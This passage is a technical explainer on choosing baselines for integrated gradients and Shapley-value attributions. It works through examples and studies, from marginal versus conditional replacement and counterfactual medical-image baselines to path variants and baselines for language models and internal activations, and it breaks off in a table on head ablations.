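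The full dataset has the same average prediction, so both choices give the same total, but they can divide it differently. Suppose a model prices a flat by multiplying its floor area by a neighbourhood rate. We want to explain the model's price of €240,000 for an 80 m² flat at €3,000 per square metre. The dataset contains three other flats.

| Reference flat | Its price | Score for area | Score for neighbourhood |
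|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m² at €3,000 | €120,000 | +€120,000 | 0 |
| 120 m² at €3,000 | €360,000 | −€120,000 | 0 |
| 60 m² at €4,000 | €240,000 | +€70,000 | −€70,000 |
| Average of all three | €240,000 | about +€23,000 | about −€23,000 |

IG and Shapley values agree on every row because the model multiplies two features. The average price is €240,000, so only the third flat is neutral. Hentschel's method would use that flat alone and attribute +€70,000 to area and −€70,000 to neighbourhood. The neutral baseline's attributions and the averaged ones both sum to zero, but the former show why the flat being explained costs the same as a typically priced flat, while the latter mix comparisons with a much cheaper flat and a much more expensive one.

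Earlier methods for finding a neutral baseline, such as the percentile method of Izzo and colleagues, construct a single point that may be unlike any real case. Hentschel uses only real cases as references and selects them without random sampling, so repeating the analysis gives the same result. The method is weaker when a model makes few neutral predictions. A confident classifier may put nearly every input close to 0 or 1, and the few inputs near the middle are likely to be unusual. Hentschel recommends reporting how many references remain and how far their average prediction is from neutral.

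### Sampling baselines to imitate Shapley values

Shapley values, like IG, can be averaged over many baselines. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the name Baseline Shapley for the version with one baseline and Random Baseline Shapley for the average over a distribution of baselines.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, also use many baselines, but to bring IG closer to Shapley values. Each baseline is a default input, such as a black image, with a random set of the real input's features copied into it. They run IG from each baseline to the real input and average the scores. The baselines represent the stages of a Shapley calculation at which some features have already switched to their input values.

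For the function min(x₁, x₂), with default (0, 0) and input (1, 3), averaging over baselines moves IG halfway to the Shapley value. IG from the default alone gave (1, 0), and the Shapley value gave (1/2, 1/2). In the average, the default gets half the weight, and the hybrids (1, 0) and (0, 3) get a quarter each. IG from these three baselines gives (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), which average to (3/4, 1/4). A gap remains because IG still moves the uncopied features together instead of one at a time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this approximation and aim only to get the relative sizes of the scores right.

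They tested the method on maze games with 12 or 20 "players", each a possible move, which are small enough to calculate exact Shapley values. Over ten runs, it ranked the moves more accurately than random, zero or mean baselines did. On 500 photographs, removing the top-ranked pixels affected the classifier about as much as it did with zero or mean baselines. So the method seems useful for someone who wants Shapley values and can't compute them exactly, but there is little sign that it improves image explanations. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (2026) connects Baseline Shapley and IG more directly, through a step-size setting that gives Baseline Shapley when set to 1 and IG when set to the number of features.

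### Should the replacements match the features that stay?

To compute Shapley values, we need the model's output when only a set S of the features is known. Something has to fill in the others, and researchers disagree about what:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[F(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Marginal replacement takes the missing values from random training examples, while conditional replacement takes them only from examples that agree with the known features. If we know that a patient is pregnant, marginal replacement will sometimes fill in "male" as the sex, but conditional replacement won't. The two methods give the same result when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

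*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with two yes/no features that always match. Suppose, for example, that half of all loan applicants own a home, that exactly the same people pay property tax, and that the model outputs 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else, without using the tax feature. The outputs and scores for an applicant who owns a home are as follows.

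| Replacement | Nothing known | Only home known | Only tax known | Both known | Score for home | Score for tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The whole difference comes from the column "Only tax known". Under conditional replacement, paying property tax implies owning a home, so the expected output rises to 1. The tax feature therefore gets half the credit for a decision that did not use it.

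Expected gradients is a marginal method rather than a conditional one. If the model's output doesn't depend on a feature, the gradient for that feature is zero at every blend of input and baseline, so the feature's score is zero for any baseline distribution. Conditional replacement can't be written as one baseline distribution, because its reference values depend on which features are known.

#### The case for marginal replacement

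Janzing and colleagues argue that an attribution is about a computer program, whose inputs cause its output. We can set one input and leave the others alone, even if the corresponding facts in the world always go together. In causal inference this is called an intervention, and marginal replacement computes its expected result. Sundararajan and Najmi also prefer marginal replacement, because conditional replacement violates the axiom they call Dummy, which says that an unused feature must score zero. The tax column shows this violation.

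Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, in which marginal scores had much smaller errors than conditional ones. These experiments add little to the argument because the researchers defined the correct score as the feature's weight times its distance from the mean. For a linear model, that is the formula for marginal Shapley values, so anyone who rejects marginal replacement would reject that definition too.

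#### The case for conditional replacement

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal replacement runs the model on inputs that could never occur. For example, splicing the pixels of one handwritten digit into another produces a jumbled image that the model wasn't trained to handle.

The researchers demonstrate the problem with a detector for unusual records. In 99 per cent of their artificial records, all 20 features are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In the rest, the first five features take the opposite value from the others. The detector classified every record correctly, and the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five highest scores. With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had little noise, and two-thirds at the highest noise level.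 Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. Marginal replacement did worse because it can splice a normal record near 0 with one near 1, which creates a record that really is unusual.

Their other argument concerns hidden discrimination. They trained a network on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 per cent of people, but the marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional scores hardly changed. The marginal score correctly reflected that the new network had stopped using the sex column, but an auditor who took it as proof of equal treatment would be wrong, since other columns carry much of the same information.

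Conditional replacement is also much harder to compute. It requires the distribution of any missing features given any known ones. Estimating that distribution usually requires training a second model, whose errors then affect the attribution scores.

#### Choosing by use

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither side is right in general. Marginal scores are true to the model, and conditional scores are true to the data.

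A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should be about the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from a lending site and set each applicant's top-ranked features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal scores. This was almost certain for a model so close to linear, because marginal scores describe the effect of setting features to the mean. But that effect is also what matters to the applicant, at least for features they can change.

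A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, because it also credited genes that the model had left out. Marginal scores also spread the credit when the model is an Elastic Net, which shares weight among correlated genes.

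The distinction is useful, but it's easy to read too much into "true to the data". In a third example, Chen and colleagues predicted mortality without using body mass index, and the index still got conditional credit because it is correlated with waist size and other features. This doesn't mean that changing someone's body mass index would change their risk. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) replaces features according to assumptions about what causes what. If two features are correlated only because of a common cause, their causal scores match the marginal ones, and if they influence each other in a loop, the scores match the conditional ones. We can't tell which case applies from the correlation alone.

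Marginal replacement is better for debugging a model or advising someone the model has judged, with references close enough to the input that the spliced inputs stay plausible. Conditional scores are more useful for finding out what information reaches the model through proxies. A related dispute is whether a test of attributions should take its right answers from the model or from the data.

### Effects that cancel in the average

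In the example with three flats, the individual scores for area were +€120,000, −€120,000 and +€70,000, but their average was about €23,000. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that area hardly mattered, although it mattered a great deal in every comparison. Scores cancel in this way when the references lie on both sides of the input, so that the feature raises the output compared with some and lowers it compared with others. In a linear model, any feature at its average value gets an average score of zero, the same as a feature that the model ignores.

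Neutral references don't prevent this. Suppose the dataset also had another €240,000 flat, with 96 m² at €2,500 per square metre. Compared with that flat, area scores −€44,000, and the average over the two neutral flats is +€13,000. Both references have a neutral price, but one is small in an expensive neighbourhood and the other is large in a cheap one.

The simplest safeguard is to keep the scores for each baseline and look at their spread before averaging. This requires a full IG run per baseline, as in the particle-physics study. Individual draws of expected gradients aren't suitable, because each uses one random point on the line, so they vary even when the baseline stays the same. If the scores fall into clear groups, such as those from larger and smaller baseline flats, reporting an average for each group is better. If a buyer asks why this flat costs more than the one next door, the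 flat next door is the only baseline needed.

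## Baselines made for each input, and the path from them

The flat next door makes a good baseline because it shares most of its features with the flat being explained. Patients with a collapsed lung seldom have a recent X-ray of the same chest without it, but a generative model can produce one. Such an image is a counterfactual baseline, the closest version of the input that lacks the property in question. IG from that baseline divides the change in the diagnosis among the pixels that changed. For text, a person can write the counterfactual, and the two texts form a minimal pair.

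Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue for input-specific baselines in medical imaging because ordinary baselines fail when a disease shows up as something missing. Manometry, for example, records the pressure along the gullet during a swallow, and some disorders appear as dark areas where the pressure should have risen. A black baseline matches these areas, so IG assigns them no attribution. The researchers therefore want a baseline that shows little evidence of the disease, is a plausible scan and lies close to the input, a combination they call semantic missingness.

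### The perfect counterfactual

By their definition, a perfect counterfactual baseline has a neutral prediction and differs from the input only on S, a minimal set of pixels that cause the input's prediction. The difference in output between the input and the baseline must depend only on S. Their first proposition is that IG from this baseline gives zero to every pixel outside S, so the scores inside S sum to the whole difference in output.

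The second proposition covers imperfect baselines. If CF* is the perfect counterfactual and b is any other baseline, then

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x;b)-\mathrm{IG}(x;CF^*)\|_2 \le C\,\|b-CF^*\|_2, \qquad C=\tfrac{L}{2}\|x-CF^*\|_2+G_\infty$$

The double bars denote straight-line distance, L limits how quickly the gradient can change from one input to another, and G∞ is the largest gradient any pixel can have along the path. Moving the baseline changes both the line along which IG takes gradients and the distance each pixel travels, and these two changes give the two terms of C.

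This inequality limits the worst possible error, so it doesn't show which of two baselines has the smaller error. If a model uses only one pixel, a baseline with the wrong values at all the other pixels still gives exactly the right scores, while a much closer baseline with a slightly wrong value at that one pixel does not. The proof also requires a gradient that changes smoothly, which rules out ReLU networks.

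### How the study made its baselines

One of the two generators is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The method starts with the diseased scan's code and adjusts it, for at most 50 steps, until the classifier is 99 per cent confident that the rebuilt scan is healthy. For a two-class model, this is far from the neutral prediction in the definition. The scores then explain the difference from a confident "healthy" prediction, rather than from the undecided point that Morasso and colleagues recommend.

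The other generator is a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. The researchers add some noise to the scan, then have the model remove it while guiding the result towards the label "healthy". This generator does not use the classifier. Training took 28 to 65 minutes for the VAEs and 11 to 41 hours for the diffusion models. Once trained, either kind made a baseline in about 2.5 seconds or less.

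The researchers tested the baselines on 80 manometry recordings, 263 X-rays of collapsed lungs and 277 brain scans with tumours, all with outlines of the diseased area. The table gives the share of total attribution that fell outside the outline.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred copy | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Average over 50 healthy scans | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
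| VAE counterfactual | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Diffusion counterfactual | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| VAE counterfactual, plain difference without IG | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Counterfactual baselines did best or tied for best in every column, but the gains are modest, and on chest X-rays a blurred copy did just as well. Most of the attribution still fell outside the outlines. More encouragingly, IG placed a smaller share outside them than the method in the last row, which uses the same VAE baselines but only maps how much each pixel changed. That improvement comes from the classifier's gradients. However, the outlines mark where the disease is, and a classifier may rely on something else.

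The true counterfactual for a real scan is unknown, so Geiger and colleagues also built a case where it was known. They took healthy brain scans, implanted a tumour-shaped object in a random half of them, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. For each scan with an implant, the original scan is the exact counterfactual. They moved the baseline gradually from the original scan, through the generated counterfactuals, to the all-zero image. As they did, the heatmaps matched the implant progressively less well, and the share of attribution outside it grew.

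### What the arithmetic guarantees

IG gives zero attribution to features that match the baseline, and every pixel outside S matches it, so the first proposition follows. The proof requires only that the classifier have a gradient. It doesn't use the neutral prediction or the claim that S causes anything. If we paint a black square in the corner of a scan and use the result as the baseline, IG puts all the attribution inside the square. In the implant experiment, even a network with random weights would have had all its attribution inside the implant when the baseline was the original scan.

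For example, suppose a classifier outputs 2 × tumour + 3 × tissue, where tumour and tissue are the brightness of the tumour area and the surrounding tissue. In the scan, the tumour area has brightness 0.9 and the tissue 0.5. In the true healthy version, the tumour area has brightness 0.4 and the tissue is unchanged.

| Baseline (tumour area, tissue) | Score for tumour area | Score for tissue | Share outside the tumour |
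|---|---|---|---|
| True healthy version (0.4, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Halfway from there to zero (0.2, 0.25) | 1.4 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Zero (0, 0) | 1.8 | 1.5 | 45% |
| Generator also darkens the tissue (0.4, 0.45) | 1 | 0.15 | 13% |
| Generator removes half the tumour (0.65, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

The first three rows follow the same pattern as the implant experiment, with more attribution outside the tumour as the baseline fades to black. But the classifier is the same in every row, and it always responds more strongly to tissue than to the tumour area. The map in the first row is clean only because the tissue didn't change between the baseline and the input. If the classifier didn't respond to tissue, tissue would score zero in all five rows, so the rising share in the implant experiment suggests that the trained classifier responded to healthy pixels somewhere along the path.

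The attributions also miss anything the two versions have in common. For example, a classifier might react to bright spots only in scans that carry a particular hospital's label. The label receives no attribution because it is in both the scan and its healthy version, even though removing it would change the diagnosis.

The attributions are still informative about the total credit and how it is divided within the changed part. The total is the change in output when the disease is removed, and two runs of the model are enough to compute it. If the classifier relies on the hospital label alone, the total is zero, which is itself an informative result. IG also shows how the total is divided, such as whether the rim of a tumour raised the output more than its centre, or whether some of the changed pixels lowered it. Rescaling a heatmap discards the total. The outline scores above come from maps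 scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a classifier that barely reacts to a tumour could score as well as one that depends on it.

### When the generator makes mistakes

The last two rows of the example show two mistakes a generator can make. If it changes healthy tissue, some attribution moves from the tumour to the changed areas where the classifier is sensitive. If it leaves some of the tumour in place, the map looks perfect but understates the tumour's effect. Only the first mistake raises the share of attribution outside the tumour's outline.

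Geiger and colleagues checked how well their generators confined changes to the diseased area. The average change per pixel was 1.7 to 5.4 times as large inside the outline of that area as outside, depending on the generator and the type of scan. Because diseased areas can be small, most of the total change can still lie outside the outline. If the outline covers 2 per cent of the image, for example, a ratio of 1.7 means that about 97 per cent of the change lies outside it.

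The researchers also used the classifier's internal features to measure how far the generated scans were from real healthy ones. For brain scans, the distance was 1,240 for diseased scans, 814 for diffusion counterfactuals, 291 for VAE counterfactuals and 16 between two sets of healthy scans. For chest X-rays, the generated scans were only slightly closer to healthy ones than the diseased scans were, at 348 and 388 compared with 414. The VAE has an advantage on this measure because its search uses the same classifier. When they added noise to the generated baselines, all their measures of heatmap quality gradually worsened on all three types of scan.

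A generator can also make a realistic image that changes different features from the ones being tested. Suppose many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and the classifier has learned to look for the tube. The classifier guides the VAE search, so the search may remove the tube and leave the lung collapsed. The diffusion model is more likely to remove both, since healthy patients have neither. A radiologist editing the image by hand would repair the lung and leave the tube, and IG would then assign the tube zero attribution. The VAE baseline makes the least medical sense, but it is the most useful for finding shortcuts like this one.

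### Real references from the input's neighbourhood

Using real images as baselines avoids the need for a generator. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues average over training images for which the model's outputs are similar to its outputs for the input. They cluster the model's outputs for all training images, find the cluster the input belongs to, and draw baselines from representative images in that cluster.

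Yang and colleagues motivate this with a function of two features that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, IG gives (2.5, 3.5) for the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) for the input (4, 4). They call this misleading because x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ at both inputs. With the reference (3, 3), the scores for (4, 4) are (3, 1), which match the weights.

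But they match only because both features moved by the same amount. With the reference (3, 2), which is also nearby, the scores are (3, 2). The zero baseline's scores aren't wrong either, since they account for the whole output of 16, part of which built up where x₂ had the larger weight.

The neighbourhoods are also less local than the name suggests. The researchers used nine clusters for one image classifier and seven for another, both trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so each cluster covers more than 100 classes on average. Two images in the same cluster can have completely different pixels but similar outputs, so the total to be divided among the features is often small.

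One test on 50,000 photographs added the top-ranked pixels first and tracked the classifier's output. Local references did somewhat better than expected gradients, which draws references from the whole training set, scoring 0.487 against 0.443 on one classifier and 0.547 against 0.526 on the other. The reverse test removes the top-ranked pixels first, so lower scores are better. There, the plain gradient beat local references on the second classifier, scoring 0.175 against 0.257. Such tests have their own problems, but even taken at face value, they show only a small advantage for local references over expected gradients.

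### What lies on the straight line

IG computes gradients at blends of the baseline and the input, and a blend of two plausible images may not be plausible. An image halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure. A counterfactual baseline reduces this problem, since only the changed part is a blend, but doesn't eliminate it. If the edge of a lung has shifted, the halfway image has two faint edges instead of one edge in between. Gradients at such off-distribution inputs can be a poor guide to how the model treats real scans.

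*Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024) describes MedXGAN, a method for medical classifiers that replaces the blends with generated images. A generator trained together with the classifier makes a plausible version of the scan for which the classifier's output is close to zero. The method then moves in small steps between the codes of the two images and decodes each step into a full image, so the lung's edge can move gradually from one position to the other. It averages the gradients over these images and multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's total change.

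This last step is exact only if every pixel changes at a constant rate, as on a straight line. For example, suppose a model's output is the square of a single pixel, and the pixel goes from 0 to 1 as α², slowly at first and then faster. The output rises by 1, but the average gradient is 2/3, so the score is 2/3 and completeness fails. Multiplying each step's gradient by the pixel's change in that step would fix this.

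Geiger and colleagues tested a version of the method, and it did worse than their counterfactual baselines. But their version blends two decoded images in a straight line, so this comparison doesn't test the path through the codes. Their stronger objection is that every image on MedXGAN's path, including the last one, comes from the generator, so the scores explain the generator's copy of the scan rather than the scan itself.

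### Guided IG

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues keep the baseline and the input but choose the path between them based on the model. They found that the gradient along the straight line was roughly ten times as large as the slope of the output in the direction of travel, so most of the gradient contributed little to the change in output along the line. That part of the gradient was also similar from one point to the next, so it added up to speckles in the heatmap instead of cancelling out.

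At each step, Guided IG recomputes the gradients and moves the 10 per cent of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute gradients towards their values in the input. Completeness still holds, and pixels that match the baseline still get zero attribution.

The rule can give no credit to the feature with the larger weight. Let the output be x₁ + 2x₂, capped at 1, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Ordinary IG gives (1/3, 2/3). Guided IG moves x₁ first because its gradient is smaller, and x₁ alone brings the output to the cap. Moving x₂ then adds nothing, so the scores are (1, 0).

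Kapishnikov and colleagues' method can limit such detours by forcing the path through evenly spaced anchor points on the straight line. In the example, one anchor at the halfway point changes the scores to (1/2, 1/2), and more anchors bring them closer to those of IG.

The researchers compared the heatmaps with areas marked by people, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Images and method | Black baseline | Black and white, averaged | Two random, averaged |
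|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, IG | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet photographs, Guided IG without anchors | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| Retina scans, IG | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Retina scans, Guided IG without anchors | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Retina scans, Guided IG with 20 anchors | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

The results on photographs support Kapishnikov and colleagues' conclusion that Guided IG works well with any baseline, but the results on retina scans don't. On the scans, Guided IG's heatmaps were close to chance when it used random baselines without anchors. With 20 anchors, they clearly beat IG's only for the first two baselines, and the choice of baseline mattered more than it did for IG.

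### Spectral IG and FRInGe

*Spectral Integrated Gradients* builds its path from the input and baseline images alone. It treats the difference between them as a table of numbers and uses the standard singular value decomposition to split it into layers, ranked by how much of the difference they account for. The largest layers usually hold broad shapes, and the smallest hold fine texture and noise. The path adds the largest layers first, whereas a straight line fades in all of them together. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* proves that this order reproduces the difference as closely as possible with a given number of layers, but acknowledges that this doesn't make the attributions faithful.

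Completeness still holds on this path, but the rule that unchanged pixels get zero does not. In a four-pixel image where three pixels rise from 0 to 1 and the bottom-right one stays at 0, the first layer alone puts that pixel at 0.45, and the second brings it back to 0. If the gradient differs between the rise and the fall, the pixel gets a nonzero score although it is the same in both images. This score could reveal some reliance on unchanged parts of a scan, but it comes from intermediate images that nobody chose for their meaning. Spectral IG is therefore a poor match for a counterfactual baseline, whose main advantage is that unchanged pixels get zero attribution.

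*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the baseline image with a target prediction in which all classes are equally likely, the same target as Tan's maximum-entropy baseline. It first computes a series of predictions leading from the model's prediction on the input to that target, then adjusts the input's pixels a little at a time so that the model's actual predictions follow the series. The series takes the shortest path under a distance based on the square roots of the probabilities. For a two-class model that starts out almost certain of one class, the probability of that class halfway along the path is about 0.85, instead of the 0.75 that simple averaging would give.

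The method still has a baseline, which is the image the search has reached when it stops. The scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the original input and for that image, even if the model is not yet undecided there. The search limits the size of each step and favours smooth images, but it doesn't require the images to look like real data, so Tan's problem of unrealistic undecided inputs remains. The target prediction can also be a tie between two chosen classes, which is useful for questions such as why the model chose "wolf" over "husky". On six ImageNet classifiers, FRInGe clearly improved one evaluation score, Magnitude Aligned Scoring, but was only competitive on the others.

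### Does a better route make the baseline matter less?

The Spectral IG study also tested its method with the same zero, mean-colour and blurred baselines. The gap in DiffID score between the best and worst baseline was 0.147 for IG and only 0.032 for Spectral IG.

Yang and colleagues introduced DiffID, which uses two partial copies of an image. One copy keeps only the top-ranked pixels and the other keeps the same number of bottom-ranked pixels, with the mean colour replacing the rest. DiffID is the difference between the model's outputs for the two copies, averaged over different numbers of pixels. It uses only the ranking of the pixels, so two heatmaps can have the same DiffID even if every score differs in size. They can also have the same DiffID when different pixels rank highest.

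A bad method can easily have a narrow range too. In Yang and colleagues' tests, random rankings did equally well at adding and removing pixels, so their DiffID is about zero whatever the baseline. Spectral IG's narrow range helps someone who needs a usable pixel ranking and has no particular comparison in mind. The three baselines still make different comparisons, which matters to someone who wants a specific one.

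## Baselines for language models and internal activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by an embedding, a long list of numbers. A blend of two photographs is still an image, but the point halfway between the embeddings of "black" and "white" is not the embedding of "grey". Steerling-8B, described by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens, so only 100,281 points in its embedding space represent any text. As Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, IG's straight line between two such points passes through others that match no real token.

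IG scores each number in a token's embedding separately. The token's score is normally the sum of these scores, which preserves completeness. Finding a baseline equivalent to a black pixel in an image is harder.

### Zeros, padding and other words

The simplest baseline replaces every embedding with zeros. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined integrated gradients (IG) along the path from this baseline in LLaMA-3.2, a small open language model. When the model predicted that a person was "liberal", the plain gradient highlighted the word "Columbia" earlier in the text. IG gave far more attribution to the first few tokens, and "Columbia" no longer stood out.

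They traced this to the start of the path. When the embeddings are at about 1 per cent of their full size, the gradients are large and fall mostly on the earliest positions. This fits the attention sink, a known tendency of language models to direct a lot of attention to the first tokens regardless of their content. Further along the path, the gradient is often largest for function words such as "and".

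Part of the distortion may come from scoring each token by the Euclidean length of its list of scores instead of their sum. The list (3, −3) has a sum of 0 but a length of about 4.2, so opposite scores no longer cancel and completeness fails. This matters most when a token's vector is near zero, because LLaMA rescales each vector to a standard size before the first layer processes it. A vector at a tenth of its full size therefore gives nearly the same rescaled result, but that result is ten times as sensitive to a small nudge. Moving the vector directly towards or away from zero barely affects the result, so these large gradients mostly cancel in a sum but not in a length.

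Padding tokens are another candidate baseline. They are added to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and the software normally hides them from the rest of the computation. Training therefore doesn't teach a model to treat a visible padding token as a blank. In the Qwen2.5 models, the padding token is also the end-of-text marker, so it isn't neutral.

Liu and colleagues compared zeros and padding as replacements for deleted words. Their test removes the 5, 10 or 20 per cent of tokens that a method ranks highest and measures how much less likely the correct next word becomes. They ran it on six models and two tasks (completing story passages and translating from German) to compare IG with three gradient methods of their own that need no baseline. With zeros, IG clearly won only one of the 12 combinations of model and task, Gemma-3 4B on translation, and it lost that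 one with padding.

| Method (Gemma-3 4B, translation) | Zeros as filler | Padding as filler |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| IG from zero | −1.34 | −0.42 |
| Gradient times input | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.06 | −0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | −0.99 | −0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.20 | −0.46 |

Scores further below zero are better. IG fell from first place to joint last among the five methods, although its attributions were the same in both columns, so zeros and padding are not interchangeable ways of removing a word. For the LLaMA and Qwen models, the new methods still scored better than the older ones. IG used a baseline of zeros throughout, so the check doesn't test how it would do with a padding baseline.

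Using a different real word as the baseline avoids strange inputs. For example, "The dog is black" and "The dog is white" are both ordinary English sentences and form a minimal pair. The comparison then explains only why the output fits "black" rather than "white". The new word should have the same number of tokens as the original so that the positions line up.

If the input and baseline differ in only one token, integrated gradients (IG) is unnecessary. IG would attribute the whole difference in output to that token, and you can measure that difference directly by running the model on both inputs. Single-token edits can therefore supply ground truth for checking attributions.

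### A mask token as a trained blank

Steerling-8B has a better way to represent a missing token than most language models. It is a masked diffusion model, trained to fill in random tokens that have been replaced with a special mask token. Madsen and colleagues argue that the model has therefore learned to treat the mask as "no information at this position", and they use the mask's embedding as the baseline for IG. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, ordinarily train on text without blanks. Replacing a token with zeros or padding therefore gives them an input unlike their training data, and the output may reflect only how the model extrapolates.

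The argument is convincing when only a few tokens are replaced with the mask, because the model was trained on such inputs. Madsen and colleagues also claim that the model was trained on the states along the path from mask to token, but this doesn't follow. The model was trained on the mask and on actual tokens, but not on the vectors between them, such as one 40 per cent of the way along the path.

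This problem is easy to avoid for a single token, because running the model with and without the mask gives IG's exact score with no need for blends.

Ordinary IG moves all the tokens together, so it starts from a prompt that consists entirely of masks. Steerling-8B's training picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each block of text and masks every token in the block with that probability. If a block has 64 tokens, the chance of masking them all is

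$$\int_0^1 t^{64}\,dt = \frac{1}{65}$$

For a prompt of four such blocks, the probability is (1/65)⁴, or about one in 18 million, so a long prompt made only of masks is rare even if the mask itself is familiar.

A mask also preserves the information that a word belongs there, so it might suit the question "what if this word were unknown?" better than "what if nobody had written it?" A developer can give other models a trained blank by fine-tuning them on masked text, but the explanation then applies to the fine-tuned model. Nguyen, who also worked on Steerling-8B, ran IG on that model with a baseline of zeros instead of masks. Comparing both baselines on Steerling-8B against known answers would directly test the argument.

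### When the model's own words are inputs

Nguyen is mainly concerned with which tokens should count as features. Given the request to translate "The dog is black" into French, a model writes "Le chien est noir" one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. When the model produces "noir", its input therefore includes "Le chien est". Those words can receive a lot of the credit for "noir" because they make certain continuations likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

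Both attributions are correct, but they answer different questions. Nguyen proposes stating the question in an "attribution contract", which specifies the score to explain, what stays fixed, which part of the output is being explained, how the model generates it and which features can receive credit.

We can keep a word fixed in IG by setting its baseline to its actual embedding. The word then stays in the input at every point of the path but scores zero. The same effect is a problem when a killer whale's black pixels score zero against a black baseline, but it is useful here.

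Nguyen ran IG from a baseline of zeros on 120 factual questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model. The model's own generated tokens received 29 per cent of the total absolute attribution, and the question received only 25 per cent. The system prompt, which holds standing instructions, received 10 per cent. The tokens that format the chat received 36 per cent, much of which went to the attention sink at the start. When Nguyen held the generated tokens fixed, only about 56 per cent of the top five prompt tokens stayed in the top five.

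If a model's summary of a document contains an invented fact, and most of the attribution falls on the words the model wrote just before it, a developer might wrongly conclude that the document played no part. The document may have prompted those earlier words, or a passage in it may have misled the model once it had written them. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

Attributions also depend on which score is being explained. A token's logit is its raw score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities. Its probability can rise because its own logit rises or because the logits of competing tokens fall. Nguyen computed attributions for the same token's logit, probability and log probability. The rank correlations between the resulting rankings of prompt tokens were only 0.47 to 0.62.

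#### When more steps don't close the gap

The usual advice to add steps until the scores satisfy completeness also fails for OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. The router's choice can switch abruptly along IG's path. If an output stays at 0 before a switch and at 1 after it, every sampled gradient is 0, so the attribution is 0 however many steps we use.

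On 60 questions, the median completeness gap was 56 per cent of the output change with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. Fixing the experts to those the router chose for the real input reduced the gap to 37 per cent with 50 steps and 17 per cent with 200. The scores then omit any contribution from the choice of experts, which is acceptable as long as the user knows it.

Steerling-8B has no such router, and its gap generally shrank with more steps. But a version trained to follow instructions still had a gap of 13 per cent after 2,048 steps, which is far more steps than Sundararajan and colleagues needed for their networks.

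### Zero, mean and swapped activations

Changing "black" to "white" alters activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, throughout the model. Researchers often want to know which of these changes led to the new output. Ablating an activation means replacing it with a reference value and running the rest of the model, so ablation needs a baseline, as IG does. The usual choices are zero, the activation's mean over many texts, and its value on a second prompt.

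Zero and mean baselines can lead to opposite conclusions. One experiment examined a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. An SAE feature is a direction in the model's activations identified by a second network, and this one was active when a word appeared for the second time. Attention heads move information between positions, and the experiment ablated the heads in one layer one at a time to find which was responsible for the feature's activity.

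| Head ablated | Change in the feature with zero | Change in the feature with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

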